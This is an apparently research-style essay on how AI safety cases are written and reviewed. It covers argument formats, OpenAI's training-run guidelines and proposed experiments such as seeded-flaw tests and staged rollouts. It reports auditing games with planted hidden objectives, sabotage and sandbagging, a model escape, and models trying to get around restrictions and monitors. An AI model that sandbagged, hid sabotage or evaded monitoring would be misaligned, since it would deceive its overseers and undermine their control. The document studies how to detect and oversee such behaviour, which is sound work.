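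The best format for a safety case may depend on the reader. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) proposes one layout in prose and another in tables. It cites research in which readers with little background knowledge did better with a fully explicit text, while knowledgeable readers learned more when they had to fill some gaps. A board could therefore receive full prose and the specialists a shorter table. The paper does not test its layouts against each other or against Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). It also recommends stating each assumption only once, because repetition can make a reader more confident than the evidence warrants.

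Companies sometimes draw diagrams for reasons that have little to do with finding flaws. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains that the software company drew a GSN diagram of its argument because external auditors expected one. To convince its own safety engineers, it prepared a second version as a Bayesian belief network, which let them express doubt in numbers and give some parts of the argument more weight than others.

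Filling in a template takes less work than drawing a new diagram, and a good template helps the author remember to include steps that are easy to forget. But there is little evidence that templates lead to better safety cases. In the papers he surveyed, Graydon found proposals for software to catch mistakes in filling in templates, such as replacing "System X" with "Railway hazards", but no evidence that authors often make such mistakes or that an ordinary review would miss them.

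A more serious mistake is to use a template that does not suit the system. For example, a developer might fill in an inability template for a model that can already cause harm if its monitors fail. Every entry might be sensible, but the document would omit the evidence on monitoring needed for the decision. A developer should therefore have to explain why a template fits before using it.

### Formal logic

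Some researchers want to translate safety arguments into symbols so that a computer can check whether the conclusions follow. John Rushby, one of the main supporters, suggests this could let experts concentrate on the parts that need human judgement. Graydon surveyed 20 papers on formal assurance arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He credits Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

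The fallacies in the 2006 study also count against checking safety arguments by computer, because a computer could not detect any of the seven kinds from the form of the argument alone. Graydon gives the example of a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a computer will conclude that Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

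The same could happen in an AI safety case. A developer could give a proof checker the rule "if a model fails our tests, it lacks the capability" and the fact that the model failed the tests. The checker would accept the conclusion that the model lacks the capability, even if the model had been sandbagging. People would still have to judge the rule, and Graydon argues that they need to see how the whole argument uses it. For instance, a time measurement that is correct for a program that runs without interruption may be misleading for one that gets interrupted.

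Formal notation is also unreadable to many of the managers, operators and safety assessors a safety case has to inform, because they never learned symbolic logic. AI tools may reduce the work of translating an argument into symbols, but they would not make the result easier for a board to read.

Formal logic is more useful as evidence about software. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a precise specification. An AI developer could try to prove that the software isolating a model blocks certain connections, and cite the proof in an ordinary written argument. Reviewers would still need to ask whether the specification covers every way the model could get out.

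### How OpenAI's guidelines compare

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include several of these practices. The company had reportedly begun to apply them internally and expected to keep revising them.

The dissent report has the best evidence behind it because it is a form of independent challenge. The Chinese wording in 卜's account doesn't make clear whether the dissenter belongs to the training team or another team. Someone from another team would be better, since a teammate may share the authors' assumptions and depend on the same manager. But either would still work for OpenAI, and the best evidence is about reviewers from outside.

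The training team must then respond. This requirement also has modest support, since most of what HSE's assessors achieved came through operators' replies to their notes. However, a reply can satisfy the rule without addressing the objection. The guidelines would be stronger if the dissenter had to tell the senior reviewers whether the reply was adequate.

Those reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto. If three reviewers each had a 40% chance of stopping an unsafe run, and judged independently, together they would stop 78% of unsafe runs. If each also wrongly vetoed 5% of safe runs, together they would stop about 14% of safe runs. In practice they will read the same safety case and may all make the same mistake, so the benefit could be much smaller.

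HSE's record offers some support for giving assessors the power to refuse a safety case, since one owner withdrew a drilling rig after failing to satisfy them. But HSE had no stake in whether the rig operated, whereas OpenAI's reviewers help run the company that wants to release the model, so the evidence for their veto is weaker.

The guidelines also call for a plan to halt all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A safety case is the argument for permitting training, so permission should end when that argument fails. There is little evidence on whether such plans work. OpenAI's halt in September followed an escape, when the need was obvious. It would be harder to halt an expensive run because someone had found a flaw in an argument. A good list of assumptions would help by showing which runs depend on the assumption that failed.

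Another rule removes some of that discretion by pausing training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Mylius's hazard analysis identified commercial pressure as a possible reason for staff to delay a shutdown, and an automatic pause avoids that delay. The rule does not help if the monitor never raises an alert, or if someone acknowledges the alert and lets the run continue.

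OpenAI also makes the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and counts safety in performance reviews. This could encourage leaders to take care, but also to play down incidents. The guidelines reduce that risk by requiring tamper-proof records of what the models do and by giving auditors enough access to check the claims.

The main omission is a structured hazard analysis. Continuous red-teaming of the isolation controls, checks on training data and monitoring for known kinds of misbehaviour are useful precautions against dangers that OpenAI has already identified. A dissenter may notice a danger that OpenAI has missed, but would have a better chance if the training team first explained how it had searched for them.

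## What pilot studies could add

Nobody knows how often reviewers catch a flawed safety case, and the accident records of older industries cannot show it. AI developers could start to find out within a year or two by running experiments.

### Why AI is easier to study, and why it is harder

An AI developer can copy a model exactly, alter one copy, and repeat a test on both thousands of times, whereas an oil company cannot build two identical platforms and plant a fault in one. Developers also release models every few months, so researchers can observe many safety decisions in the time an older industry takes to make a few.

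AI agents can also serve as some of the reviewers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, and that there are too few expert auditors to produce meaningful statistics. By contrast, researchers can run many copies of an AI agent from the same starting point. But agents are an imperfect substitute, because they sometimes fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

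Research is also harder because only a few companies build frontier models, so even a study of all of them would cover few independent organisations. Most of their safety cases and incident records are confidential. Methods change fast, so a detection rate measured on inability arguments may poorly predict the rate for the control arguments that replace them a year later. Pilot studies can provide mechanism evidence, and outcome evidence about minor incidents, but catastrophes are too rare for these studies to show that safety cases prevent them.

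### What auditing games have found

The nearest existing work is the auditing game, in which one team plants a problem in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a game at Anthropic in 2025, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). The successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it.

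Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings were key to winning, which also suggests that access matters.

The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues was also an auditing game, with one investigating team. After the first phase, the only model the team considered fit to deploy was sandbagging.

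*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a game with easier targets. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and left two harmless. A researcher who audits the company's new models worked with an automated agent and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Anthropic had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch models that hide their sabotage.

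Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours spread across them. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. The training method mattered as much as the tools, with average success of 51% on the type of model that was easiest to audit and 22% on the hardest, although both types had the same behaviours. A detection rate from one auditing exercise may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

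Finding a flaw in a model also differs from finding one in an argument. An auditor who suspects a model is flawed can try another prompt, but a reviewer of a safety case has to notice that a conclusion does not follow or that nobody ran a necessary test, and may be unable to run the missing test. Either kind of flaw can occur without the other. METR found an inadequate argument for a conclusion it thought was correct, and the reasoning in a dangerous model's safety case could be sound but based on misleading test results. So a team that is good at auditing games might still approve a bad safety case.

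### Planting flaws in safety cases

A seeded-flaw test would measure how well reviewers find flaws in arguments. Experts would plant serious flaws in some safety cases and leave others unaltered. A planted flaw might be a capability test that measures the wrong skill, or a top claim that covers uses nobody tested. Without knowing which cases had been altered, reviewers would look for problems and decide whether to approve each release. The main measure would be the detection rate. The researchers would also count how often reviewers rejected unaltered cases, because a reviewer could catch every flawed case by rejecting all of them.

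A first test could use 40 flaws spread over ten safety cases, plus ten unaltered cases. Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 40, or 75%. The 40 are only a sample of the flaws that reviewers might meet, so the researchers need an interval around that figure. Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of flaws caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%.

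Even this rough result would help a board. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe and reviewers accept 95% of the safe ones. If the detection rate is unknown, the chance that an accepted system is unsafe could be anywhere from zero to 10.5%. If reviewers catch unsafe systems as often as they catch planted flaws, a detection rate of 60–86% narrows that range to 1.6–4.5%. The board would then know that its reviewers are not nearly useless, but that they still miss many flaws.

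The interval is somewhat too narrow because flaws in the same safety case are not independent. A reviewer who knows a lot about sandbagging may catch all four flaws in one case and none in another. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between flaws in the same case, the 40 flaws provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 56–88%. Narrowing it to five percentage points on either side would take about 290 independent flaws.

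The main threat to validity is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Experts can plant only the kinds of flaw they already understand, while real flaws have survived the authors' checks. A planted passage may also clash with the text around it, and reviewers who know they are in a test expect to find something. The board should therefore treat 75% as a likely overestimate. Researchers could reduce the problem by restoring real mistakes that authors had since corrected, such as Anthropic's error about training pressure, but because someone has already found those mistakes, they may also be easier to find than undiscovered ones.

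Tests of people in other fields give little reason to expect a high detection rate. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes a study that planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers. More than 400 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, read each paper and found three errors or fewer on average. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case, much longer than a journal review takes, so the reviewers' detection rate may not apply to such thorough work.

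The closest test of AI reviewers used research plans. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs, and a choice counted as correct only if the model made it with the designs shown in either order. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% of pairs.

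A reviewer of a real safety case has no corrected copy for comparison. When the models scored each design separately, the best of them scored the sound one higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models sometimes preferred a flawed design because it was more detailed or followed common practice, which would be worrying in a reviewer of a polished safety case. They did better on difficult pairs when the researchers told them that one design had a flaw. That supports the concern that reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than usual.

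Ebadian and colleagues also had people with graduate training check a sample of the planted flaws, and estimated that 86% were real and important. At that rate, about six of the 40 flaws in the safety case test would not be, and a reviewer would be right to ignore them. Independent experts should therefore check every planted flaw before the test begins.

### Comparing a structured case with ordinary prose

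Another experiment would test whether the structured argument helps. Researchers would prepare eight short safety cases, four of them with a fatal flaw, and produce three versions of each. The first would set out the argument and evidence in CAE, the second would present them as an ordinary prose report, and the third would contain only the evidence. Researchers would then assign each reviewer at random to one version and give everyone the same amount of time. Without the third version, the experiment could show only whether the argument's layout mattered.

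Researchers would compare how often reviewers reject the flawed cases with how often they reject the sound ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of flawed cases rejected, they would need about 170 judgements of flawed cases in each group. If each reviewer judged four flawed cases, the study would need almost 130 reviewers across the three groups, and more if one person's judgements tend to be right or wrong together.

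Medical journals have already run experiments on this scale. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of randomised trials, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied widely. A structured tool did better in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. Beginners using the tool judged an average of 6.39 out of nine aspects of a trial report correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual review process. But the beginners had also completed a training module, and the tool tested whether a paper reported the right information, which is easier to check than whether an argument is sound.

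The experiment's main weakness is its scale. Volunteers might read a short safety case in an afternoon, but a real one can run to hundreds of pages, and structure could matter much more at that length. It is also hard to produce a fair prose version for comparison. If its writers work from the structured version, they will copy much of its clarity, and the experiment will understate the benefit of structure. If they work from the raw evidence, they may write a different argument, and the experiment will no longer isolate the effect of format.

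Researchers could reuse the same materials to find out whether regulators can judge safety arguments at all. Critics of safety case regimes say that checking compliance with fixed rules takes less skill than judging an unfamiliar argument. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014), Holloway and Johnson proposed testing this in aviation, beginning with a survey of regulators' education, training and daily work. Experiments would then test three hypotheses:

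- Regulators know enough to check whether a system complies with current standards.
- They do not know enough to compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion.
- They do not know enough to judge a safety argument that does not rely on compliance with current standards.

Holloway and Johnson considered the first almost certainly true. They thought too few regulators would volunteer to produce a statistically significant result, and that only the comparison of arguments might work with other people in place of regulators. The researchers would also need a system realistic enough to be relevant but simple enough for them to know the right answer. A seeded-flaw test could partly solve this problem, since the organisers know which arguments they have damaged. AI regulators could make the experiment easier by including it in their training for new assessors.

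### Reviewing the same case twice

Two outside teams could review the same safety case separately, with the same evidence and time. Each would list the serious flaws it found and recommend approval or refusal. Comparing their results would show how far the verdict depends on who does the review.

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If the teams work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the second team has probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain.

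The main threat is that there may be flaws neither team knows how to look for. Those flaws will not affect the overlap, so the estimate will usually be too low. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded objections describe the same flaw, and experts may disagree, as they did when Rohlinger and colleagues compared ratings of AI-written objections.

Ten safety cases, each reviewed by two teams, would be a reasonable start. At four person-months per review, the 20 reviews would take 80 person-months, though a developer that already pays for one outside review would need to add only the second. The reviews would produce plenty of flaws to compare, but ten cases would be too few to estimate precisely how often the teams reach the same verdict. If they agreed on eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of agreement would run from 49% to 94%.

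*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) provides a precedent from hospitals. Two teams separately analysed how the use of two antibiotics could go wrong, and the researchers compared the teams' findings with observations of the real process and with the hospital trust's database of incidents.

### Scoring predictions against later incidents

AI researchers could also check safety cases against incidents. Before each release, the authors and reviewers would record their defeaters and estimate the chance of specific events. They might predict whether someone will publish a jailbreak that defeats the main safeguards within 90 days, or whether the model will use a password without permission in the next six months. A comparison group would make the same predictions from the test results alone. An outside body would hold all the predictions, and judges who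 had not seen them would decide which events had happened.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such predictions:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, while someone who gives it 20% scores 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would also count how many incidents matched a recorded defeater, to see whether the safety case had anticipated the problems that occurred.

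A study with five predictions for each of 20 releases would have 100 predictions from each group. Rushby and colleagues suggested a simpler version for aircraft software. They would ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems might ever fail because of a certain kind of fault, then check how many such systems had been in use without failing.

The biggest difficulty is that if a team records that a safeguard may fail and then repairs it, the incident never happens and the warning looks mistaken. The researchers would have to record such repairs and ask for a new prediction after each one. Companies may also overlook incidents or decline to report them. No one can score a prediction that a catastrophe has a one-in-ten-million chance of happening this year, so good scores on common incidents would only be indirect evidence about rare ones.

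### Tracking changed decisions

A safety case that never changes a decision is probably not worth producing. To find out how often safety cases change decisions, a team could record its planned design, safeguards and release date before starting one. It could then log every change and the reason for it, such as a test result, the hazard analysis, a gap in the argument or a reviewer's objection. HSE's issue notes provided a similar record for offshore oil, but they covered only changes that followed the regulator's review.

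The pilots would measure how many important changes a safety case prompts per month of staff time. About 20 safety cases from several developers would give a useful first estimate. Teams might credit the safety case with changes they would have made anyway, especially if managers want it to look successful. An outside auditor should therefore check a sample of logged changes against emails and design records, and compare the sample with logs from similar projects without safety cases. The auditor should also judge whether each change made the system safer, since some changes may improve only the paperwork.

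### Introducing safety cases in stages

A large AI developer could create the comparison group that the British offshore data lacked by introducing safety cases to its teams in a random order. Suppose 12 teams take part for five quarters. None uses safety cases in the first quarter, and three more teams start in each of the next four. By the end, the developer has 30 team-quarters with safety cases and 30 without. It can compare teams that have started with teams that are still waiting, which helps separate the effect of safety cases from other changes at the company.

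Serious incidents would be too rare to compare, so the company might count attempts by models to get around their restrictions. If each team has about four attempts a quarter, the company would expect 120 in the 30 team-quarters without safety cases. If safety cases cut attempts by a third, it would expect 80 in the 30 team-quarters with them. A simple comparison would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat less after adjusting for differences between teams and quarters.

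Safety cases may change what people report, which is the main threat to a pilot study. A team that has just written about a danger may notice it more often, so its figures could get worse while its system gets safer. Monitoring every team automatically from the start would reduce this problem. Teams still waiting to start may also copy methods from those that have started, which would hide some of the benefit of safety cases.

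A company might reasonably refuse to delay safety cases for its most dangerous projects. It could still introduce them in stages for less capable models, where nobody yet knows whether they are worth the cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins wanted safety cases to be compared with a rival method, and a staged introduction would come close to that, though they expected case studies to be more practical than experiments.

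### Who could run the studies

Each study needs different access, and each could produce results that count against a different claim about safety cases.

| Study | Who could run it | Access needed | Result that would count against safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | A university or government institute | Realistic safety cases and reviewers' time | Reviewers miss most serious flaws, or reject sound cases about as often as flawed ones. |
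| Structured case or prose | A university | Safety cases and their evidence, with secrets removed | People who see only the evidence judge as well as those who also see an argument. |
| Two reviews | Two outside evaluators | The same confidential evidence for both | The teams agree on verdicts little more often than chance would produce. |
| Predictions | An outside body that holds the predictions | Incident records after release | Authors and reviewers predict incidents no better than people who see only the test results. |
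| Changed decisions | A developer with an outside auditor | Design and release records | Dozens of safety cases lead to almost no important changes. |
| Staged introduction | A large developer with outside statisticians | Monitoring data from every team | Incidents do not fall, or they rise because teams spend less time on testing. |

A disappointing result would be strong evidence only if the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit. Before they start, the researchers should therefore publish their measures and the size of effect they hope to find. Developers should agree in advance that the results will be published, even if they are bad, or the public record will contain mostly successes.

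Some of this work could be done despite secrecy. Graydon and Holloway suggested that companies give their data to a trusted broker, who would combine it and remove identifying details before passing it to researchers. They also suggested letting engineers spend some working time as volunteers in experiments, just as professionals already spend time reviewing papers. But there are only a few frontier developers, so anonymous data may be easy to trace to its source, and the broker might have to publish only combined results.

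Researchers should probably begin with the seeded-flaw test. It requires no access to a frontier model, a small version could take months instead of years, and the experiments on format and on regulators could reuse its safety cases.
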